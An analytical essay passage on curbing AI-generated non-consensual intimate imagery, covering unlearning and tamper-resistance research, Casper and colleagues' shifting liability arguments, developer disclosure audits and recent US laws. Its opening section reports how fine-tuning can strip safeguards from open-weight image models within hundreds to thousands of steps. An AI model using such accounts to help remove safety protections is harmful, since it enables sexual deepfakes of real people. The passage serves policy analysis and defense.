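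### Unlearning and tamper resistance

A developer that has already trained its model on unfiltered data can still try unlearning. It is unclear how tamper-resistant the change would be, meaning how much further training it would take to undo it. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that they say withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on NSFW content. But in his FAR.AI talk, Casper said that the best safeguards added after training usually last "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best."

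The higher figure comes from *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025), which used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its method alternates between training on harmless pictures, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and training on unwanted pictures, to make the model do worse on them and to replace its internal responses to them with random noise. The noise is needed because a model that has stopped producing something can still retain the information internally, and fine-tuning can quickly recover it. An older method without this protection quickly lost its effect, and another blocked relearning but damaged the model's ability to learn anything else.

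For the NSFW test, Abdalla and his co-authors used some of 40 pornographic images for the defense and the rest for the attack. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the protected model still produced noise or failed pictures. A real modifier would have thousands of images, not fewer than 40, and could try other settings, so the number of steps alone is little evidence of how the method would hold up on Civitai. In a similar test with painting styles, the defense held completely only until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce the training pictures, although it could not apply the style to a new subject.

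The two figures also come from different kinds of testing. Casper and colleagues note that inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defenses, the best last only several hundred steps. Most of that evidence is about language models, so it doesn't refute the Stable Diffusion result, but it is a reason not to rely on the 2,500 figure until other researchers have attacked this defense.

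*Video Deepfake Abuse* says that existing methods offer a barrier to misuse without significantly affecting a model's other abilities. Casper is more doubtful in the technical literature. He and his co-authors write in the 2026 paper that it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough tamper resistance to create a meaningful barrier. They point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

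### When an unsafe model is already public

Even if a developer built a generator that resisted fine-tuning well, Stable Diffusion 1.x and Wan would still be on many private computers, and people could keep using them for NCII. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They answer that safeguards can reduce the total amount of abuse even when some people get around them, and they compare the problem to online piracy.

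They cite a 2023 Hudson Institute publication by Smith, which reported that legal sales rose by 11 to 14 percent when search engines removed links to pirated material. Danaher and co-authors similarly concluded that people turn to legal sources when search engines rank piracy sites lower. Pirated copies were still available, but many people did not look hard enough to find them.

This is good evidence that small obstacles can change behavior on a large scale, but it fits NCII less well. Someone who cannot find a pirated film can buy or rent it, but a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. A person who wants one might give up or search harder, and we can't tell from film sales which is more likely. A pirate also has to find each new film, while someone who has found a suitable model can use it indefinitely. Because the studies looked at changes to search results, not to the films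 themselves, they support moderation by hubs, app stores and search engines more directly than they support data filtering or unlearning.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how users regrouped after a 2018 ban, as they later did when Civitai removed models of real people. Reddit banned a deepfake forum with over 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a dedicated site. Casper's argument depends on how many stopped instead, and that number is unknown.

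The reply also relies on who the perpetrators are. Kamachee and colleagues write that a substantial fraction are teenagers, though they give no percentage. Teenagers often act on impulse and rarely have the skill to fine-tune a model, so even a modest obstacle could stop many of them. But they mostly don't need to fine-tune anything, because they can use a nudify app. If the app's operator needs a few days to get around a safeguard, that work can serve thousands of customers. The obstacles a teenager notices are a missing app, a blocked payment or a refused request. The number of teenage perpetrators is therefore a persuasive reason to act against apps and hosted image editors, but a much weaker reason to safeguard the weights.

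Their last premise is that early releases have a lasting influence. LAION-5B, the dataset behind the first Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022, but its makers didn't release a version that dealt with the CSAM in it until August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. Kamachee and colleagues add that early models shape what users expect and what others build, so a careless release can create a community devoted to getting around safeguards.

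The history supports safeguards, but it also supports the objection to them. If early models remain available, a safe model that arrives later has to compete with them, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost that competition. Safeguards are most likely to work when a new ability first appears, before anyone has published an unprotected version. They can still help later if new models are so much better that abusers would want to switch, since effective safeguards would leave abusers with older, less convincing tools. But nearly every developer of a leading open model would have to take part, because one capable model without good safeguards would give modifiers a new starting point.

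## Who should answer for the harm, and under what rules

Since 2022, Casper has held developers and hubs responsible for foreseeable misuse, but what he asks them to do has changed considerably.

### The argument of 2022

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew first considered OpenAI, which kept DALL-E 2's weights private but showed that such a model was possible and published many details of how it was built. They argued that once people know something works, it becomes easier to raise money for a copy, even if the original developer keeps the method secret. OpenAI also had reason to expect copies, because others had already imitated its language model GPT-3. Yet its long report on DALL-E 2's risks barely mentioned the possibility.

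Stability AI then made an open copy with weak safeguards, and Hugging Face offered it to the public. Casper and his co-authors called Hugging Face a repeat offender because earlier that year it had temporarily hosted GPT-4chan, a model that produced hate speech. In their view, a company should answer for all foreseeable consequences of what it releases, including uses it advises against. All three companies could have foreseen the fake nudes, so all three share responsibility.

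The case against OpenAI is the weakest of the three. Stability AI named DALL-E 2 as a main inspiration, but the paper that Kamachee and colleagues cite for Stable Diffusion's method dates from 2021, before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. OpenAI may have created the excitement and helped attract the money, but it didn't provide the basic technique. Blaming a company for inspiring a careless imitator would also make almost any published advance blameworthy. The three authors came close to accepting that, since they wanted researchers to curtail work on powerful general models altogether.

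For systems that developers did build, Casper and colleagues proposed three design principles. The first was that developers should build a model for a limited purpose and make sure that others can't easily fine-tune it for a harmful one. Open-weight image generators can hardly meet this standard, since users can undo their safeguards. In the shorter version on the Alignment Forum, they wrote that if such limits can't work in practice, nobody should develop or release unwieldy general models.

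They also wanted limited access, which could mean filtering prompts, choosing who may use a model, or keeping its training details secret. Finally, they wanted developers to publish a full cost-benefit analysis and explain why the benefits are greater. They thought DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion failed this test because general-purpose image generators had no fundamental social benefit apart from entertainment.

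### The FTC and victims' lawsuits

They looked to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, to enforce such expectations. The FTC can seek a court order to stop a harmful business practice. Their example was Google Buzz, a social network launched in 2010 that revealed whom its users emailed most, sometimes including their doctors. The FTC called this deceptive, and Google had to set up a privacy program with regular independent audits. In a later case about children's privacy, the agency made Google change how YouTube worked.

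The authors recognized that the FTC's approach to Google Buzz might not work for image generators. The FTC could call Buzz deceptive because Google had broken its own privacy promises, whereas OpenAI and Stability AI had made no promises about how their models would behave and relied on users to act responsibly. The FTC also tends to act only after harm has occurred. The authors therefore wanted basic safety requirements that apply before release.

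They adopted two proposals for victims from Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Victims should be able to sue without publishing their names, and courts should be able to order platforms to remove, block or de-link the images. They added law professor Lauren Scholz's argument that private lawsuits still work when an agency lacks money or political will. Citron's proposals concern the sites that spread the images and would not make a model's developer pay, so the essay's legal part was milder than its verdict on OpenAI and Stability AI.

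### Objections on the forums

The long version drew 11 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Christoffersen, posting as philljkc, wrote three of the replies. Another detailed reply, written as "we" on the authors' behalf, is now labeled "anonymous."

One critic compared dismissing entertainment to rejecting film in the 1910s because it could spread propaganda. Someone replied anonymously that film had obvious uses in education and communication, and that the fun of image generators was unlikely to outweigh the harm of sexual deepfakes. Another comment suggested an educational use, replacing slides full of text with pictures. Christoffersen liked the idea but thought a model trained on a smaller collection, such as figures from scientific papers, would probably serve that purpose with less risk. He gave no evidence that such a narrow model would be good enough. On the Alignment Forum,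 a commenter expected artists, game developers and interior designers to use these models extensively, and pointed out that free software helps people who can't afford paid services. The critics have had the stronger case, and by 2025 Casper himself, with Kamachee and their co-authors, was crediting image generators with positive uses in graphics and art.

The comment about slides also pointed out that society doesn't regulate cameras just because voyeurs misuse them. Christoffersen agreed that the decision should rest on costs and benefits, and said his complaint was that companies released models without arguing that the benefits were greater. He didn't address the comparison with cameras, but he could have answered that a voyeur has to get a camera near the victim, while someone with an image generator needs only a picture she has posted. Still, the comparison shows that serious misuse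 alone isn't enough to decide whether a technology should be available.

Another commenter wanted the law to target how people use the technology. The commenter noted that Photoshop can also produce fake pornography, and that societies regulate what people do with gene editing while leaving the research fairly free. Legislators could make it a crime to create or share sexual deepfakes. Christoffersen replied that legal limits on use would satisfy him, but that nobody yet had good technical means of enforcing them, so developers might delay more powerful models until someone did. His point about enforcement is strong for open-weight models, because the police have little to find when someone makes a picture offline and never shares it, but it is weaker when perpetrators circulate the pictures.

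The critic who had brought up film also argued that if OpenAI hadn't built DALL-E 2, someone else would have. The authors accepted that such generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and thought a delay would have given regulators and safety researchers time to catch up. They didn't estimate the length of that delay. When the critic asked whether they wanted government bans, the anonymous reply was, "We do not advocate for government bans." The reply instead cited regulatory tools such as the FTC's powers.

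The same critic said that the essay lacked any measure of the harm, and asked whether it meant something like 100 victims a year. The reply cited a 2019 study that found about 15,000 deepfakes online. That number counts deepfakes, not victims, and it predates the models in dispute, so it can't show what Stable Diffusion added. The authors declared that the models failed a cost-benefit test without estimating the harms or the benefits, though they demanded a complete analysis from developers. They also warned that defending the models' entertainment value against sex crimes would look terrible for the effective altruism movement. That may be true, but it doesn't help determine whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

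### What changed by 2025

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and their co-authors take a different view of open release, valuing open-weight models for distributing power and supporting open safety research. They call powerful open-weight models "likely inevitable" and argue that developers and hubs could greatly reduce NCII without a ban on them. They also accept that AI could be used to make sexual content ethically if the adults involved consented, including to the use of their pictures as training data.

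Their accusation is also narrower. They blame developers who train a realistic video generator without effective NSFW filtering, add too few safeguards afterward and then publish the weights. A developer that took those precautions could publish its weights without blame. They also blame hubs that don't look for abusive models themselves. OpenAI, which shared the blame in 2022, now appears mainly as the company that protected DALL-E 2 well.

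The new position partly follows from an exception in the old one. In 2022 the authors said that work on risky abilities could be justified if progress was inevitable and the only choice was between more and less dangerous models. Casper now thinks this describes open-weight models. However, only he and Yew signed both texts, so some of the difference may come from the later text's five other authors.

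Foreseeability matters more in the later argument, because developers of video generators in 2025 could see what had happened to Stable Diffusion. But blaming a company for leaving out a safeguard also requires showing that the safeguard would have helped. Kamachee and colleagues make that claim when they call the harm "mitigatable." There is better evidence that moderation by hubs helps than that protections in the weights do, so the charge against hubs is easier to support.

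### What developers disclose

The researchers read the English-language technical reports for the ten video-model families in their search counts to find out what precautions developers had taken. They noted whether each report discussed the four measures the researchers recommend and whether the model's license mentioned NCII.

| Subject | Model families that mention it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or curating training data | Wan 2.x, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1 (all in less than a paragraph) |
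| Fine-tuning for safety, unlearning or tamper resistance | Cosmos |
| Tests for NSFW abilities | CogVideoX (less than a paragraph) |
| Staged release | None |
| NCII in the license | Stable Video Diffusion, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, Cosmos |

None of the ten reported testing its model under harmful fine-tuning. The most common precaution was a nearly unenforceable license term. LTX-Video and SeedVR2 had no precautions in any category.

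The researchers then wrote to all ten developers. Only the makers of CogVideoX replied. In a brief response, they said they had done some NSFW filtering and testing, but didn't say how much they had filtered.

A developer can take a precaution without writing about it, so the audit measures disclosure, not safety. Kamachee and colleagues say the lack of disclosure may mean that the industry habitually skips known safeguards, but they concede that they can't describe actual practice precisely. Less disclosure also didn't always mean more abuse. SeedVR2 had no NSFW results in the Reddit sample, probably because it restores existing video and is little use for creating new scenes. Cosmos's developer disclosed the most, and the model had very few NSFW results in the sample. But the developer built it for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and that purpose may explain the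 low number better than its safeguards do.

The researchers want disclosure rules partly because volunteering information can backfire. In their own paper, they criticized Alibaba for the one sentence it wrote about filtering Wan's training data, while companies that wrote nothing gave them less to criticize. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of staying silent.

### Laws against the images

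Most of the law on NCII applies after someone has made the image. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish NCII, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The FTC enforces the removal rule, which gives it a clearer role than it had in 2022, though that role still begins only after publication.

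The act binds people who publish the images and platforms where users share content. It doesn't require an open-weight developer to filter training data or test a model. A hub might have to remove a sexual sample picture of a real person, but the removal rule probably doesn't cover a LoRA adapter that could produce the same picture, because the adapter is not a picture. The act also relies on victims to report images, whereas Casper wants hubs to search for abusive models before anyone complains.

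### Laws against the tools

Arkansas has come closest to the rule Casper wants for developers. Kamachee and colleagues quote Act 827, enacted in April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue a "provider or developer of image generation technology" that someone used to make a deepfake, if the company "did not have reasonable safeguards in place." That wording covers open-weight developers. It may also cover a hub that runs an image editor on its own site, but it is less clear whether it covers a hub that only offers files for download.

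Much would depend on which safeguards a court considered reasonable. Stability AI could have argued that the first Stable Diffusion's removable filter was one, though Casper would hardly accept that. Arkansas passed the act seven months before *Video Deepfake Abuse* came out, so the paper can't have influenced it.

Other legislators have banned the tools. The European Union has banned nudification tools, and Minnesota adopted a ban that took effect on August 1, 2026. The Minnesota law covers anyone who "owns or controls" a website, application, software or other service. They must not let users access, download or use it to nudify a picture, which means adding a realistic intimate body part that the original photograph of an identifiable person didn't show. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, advertising such tools is also illegal, and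 the people depicted can sue. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports civil penalties of up to $500,000, citing CBS Minnesota.

Because the law covers downloads, it seems to apply to hubs that distribute nudifying models, as well as to apps. It could also apply to a developer that posts such a model on its own site. How it applies once the weights have spread is less clear, since a developer doesn't control other people's copies.

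There is also an exception for tools that require the substantial application of technological or artistic skill to direct and control the output (Davis and Pampuch, 2026, *Nudification technology*). That would protect ordinary photo-editing software. A hub might argue that it also protects raw model files, because they take some expertise to run. But the exception concerns skill in shaping the picture, and once a model is installed, a user may only need to type a sentence.

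### The free-speech objection

xAI, whose Grok is a closed model, was the first company to challenge the Minnesota law. It sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. Federal district judge Donovan Frank twice declined to block the law, largely because he thought xAI had waited too long to sue. On October 2, 2026, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* report. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it isn't a ruling that such bans are unconstitutional.

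On the blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick accepted that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping this abuse but called the law badly drafted. It applies even if the person shown doesn't object to the picture. The legal commentator Kathryn Tewson pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked it to show her in a bikini, because the definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh. xAI added in its court filing that the law has no exemption for medical or political images and no protection for companies that police misuse. In 2020, the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's earlier law on sharing intimate images partly because that law included such limits.

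These objections would apply less to a law built on Casper's proposals. A duty to adopt reasonable safeguards gives a careful company a defense, which xAI says Minnesota's law lacks. Consent is harder to address. A hub can ask whether the person depicted agreed to a model of her face, but a developer that filters nudity out of its training data also removes the model's ability to make consensual nude images. A company may choose to do that, but if a state required it, courts would have to decide whether the rule restricted too much lawful expression.

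### Hassan's letter to Hugging Face

Senator Maggie Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, which the Joint Economic Committee published on July 30, 2026, is unusually direct about hubs, though it is a request for information and creates no new legal duty. Hugging Face had reportedly admitted to a "gap" in the safeguards that some makers of image editors adopted, but had also said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan output across the whole site. Hassan asked whether the company had tried either, and what had stopped it. She also asked how many hosted tools it had found that could make NCII, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one.

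Hassan also asked the company how it divides the work of preventing misuse with the person running a hosted tool, the developer of the underlying model and any outside service provider. That list is similar to the supply chain Casper describes, and her letter, which requested answers by August 20, also refers to "foreseeable harm." But she relied on WIRED's reporting, the AI Forensics audit and a law article about companies that control access to generative AI. She didn't cite Casper, so the resemblance isn't evidence that he influenced her.

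### The burden on small developers

Rules for developers would burden some more than others. Kamachee and colleagues warn that staged release may be harder for academics and small developers, who may lack the means to run a model for the public before publishing it. A penalty of $500,000 would mean little to Alibaba but could ruin a start-up. If only large companies could afford to comply, regulation would work against Casper's hope that open models will spread power more widely.

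Some of his other demands cost much less to meet. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a classifier that LAION, the dataset's maker, had already built. Basic fine-tuning tests are also cheap, and disclosure mostly takes time. A regulator could require these measures of everyone and require staged release only of companies that can afford it.

Such rules would still be hard to apply to developers abroad. An American state attorney general might struggle to collect a penalty from Alibaba, which is in China. American officials can more easily enforce rules against Hugging Face, which distributes foreign models, because it has an office in Brooklyn.
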